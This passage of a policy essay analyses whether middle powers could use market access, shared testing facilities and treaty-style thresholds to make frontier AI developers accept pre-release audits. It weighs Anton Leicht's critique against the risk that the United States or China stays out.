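The example assumes that large markets apply the penalty to countries, but Macron and others want governments to apply it to AI companies. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr argue that middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members should make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-release testing and independent audits. LaForge and Orr also want these countries to share testing facilities and to agree on red lines for frontier AI by the Geneva summit in June 2027.

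The argument depends on how many countries demand the same tests. Suppose a developer earns 10 in each of ten countries, and passing the tests costs it 30. It would give up a single market rather than comply, but it earns more by complying if at least four countries demand the tests. Competition also encourages compliance, because a developer that leaves a market loses its customers there to rivals.

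Anton Leicht, a critic of middle-power AI regulation, doubts that this can work. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his 2026 essays, the EU's AI Act, the leading attempt, has faltered: officials have repeatedly delayed it, and enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile. He also argues that no international instrument can bind an American government that treats control over domestic AI development as a strategic necessity. Europe could once regulate foreign technology companies while few people were paying attention, but that is no longer possible. Leicht concludes that these states should focus on how people and companies use AI within their borders.

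Events in 2026 give Leicht some support. When Washington cut off Anthropic's newest models in June, European leaders complained about losing access, which makes it harder to believe that they would refuse the same models over a failed audit. According to Broadband Breakfast, Macron pleaded with Trump not to restrict such models to the United States and promised more money for France's own AI industry as insurance. The American government could also forbid a company from giving foreign auditors access. In the example, a threat from Washington worth more than 70 to the developer would outweigh all ten markets.

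The EU may not want a new body. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to Report. Without the EU, LaForge and Orr's coalition would lose its largest market.

A narrower disagreement is whether companies would apply one market's rules worldwide. They often did with privacy law, since companies that had rebuilt their data systems for Europe had little reason to run weaker ones elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues report one view that AI is different, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra documents only for Europe. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a different model for each market would be expensive.

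Both can be right about different rules. A developer can easily limit its compliance with a disclosure rule to one market. But a test before release produces knowledge that is useful everywhere, and a developer that fixes a fault probably fixes it for all its customers. Market access is therefore a reasonable tool for getting models tested, but a poor one for stopping a dangerous model from existing, because it controls only what companies sell inside the coalition. A criminal in another country could use an AI agent to attack a bank in Barbados even if the agent were barred from the Barbadian market. Leicht's alternative has the same problem, since rules on local use would not reach that criminal either.

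### If Washington or Beijing stays out

Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that either the United States or China had made commitments in Bridgetown. Renata Dwan and Amandeep Singh Gill have pointed out that neither country backed earlier central initiatives on AI safety. The United States was due to send a senior diplomat and China some experts, and the US treasury secretary attended Macron's meeting in Paris, according to ABC Color, so both countries are at least following the discussions.

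Suppose that 3 of the 7 points our middle-income state would lose by staying out come from the American market, 2 from the Chinese and 2 from everyone else. If the United States stays out of the certifying body, the state loses only 4 by staying out too. With funding of 6, it still joins, because joining leaves it at −3 and staying out at −4. If China also stays out, the state loses only 2 by staying out, so it joins only if the fund pays more than 7. A body without the two largest AI powers would need more money to attract members but have fewer rich members to provide it.

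The body would be weakened in different ways if the United States or China stayed out. Without the United States, it would probably have no dependable access to unreleased American models and little control over exports of American chips. Some American developers might cooperate anyway, as Anthropic and OpenAI did by signing the Paris Call, but their government could stop them. Without China, members could still test the many Chinese models that anyone can download, but they could not verify how Chinese companies train new ones. The American government would also have an excuse to resist inspections that China had avoided.

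Some benefits would remain even if both were absent. Members could share incident reports, train evaluators, test downloadable models in their own languages and write common terms for buying AI. But the Network already does part of this while requiring much less of its members, so a state should not accept a strict audit just for these benefits.

Founders could let states sign early but delay their obligations until enough others have joined. The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, took effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's 1990 emissions. Russia's ratification met the condition, and the treaty entered into force in 2005 without the United States. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by 44 named states, including the United States and China. It opened for signature in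 1996 and is still not in force. A frontier-standards body could follow Kyoto and set its threshold by share of the AI market. A threshold low enough to reach without the United States and China might leave the penalties too weak to matter, while one that required either country would let that country keep the body from starting.
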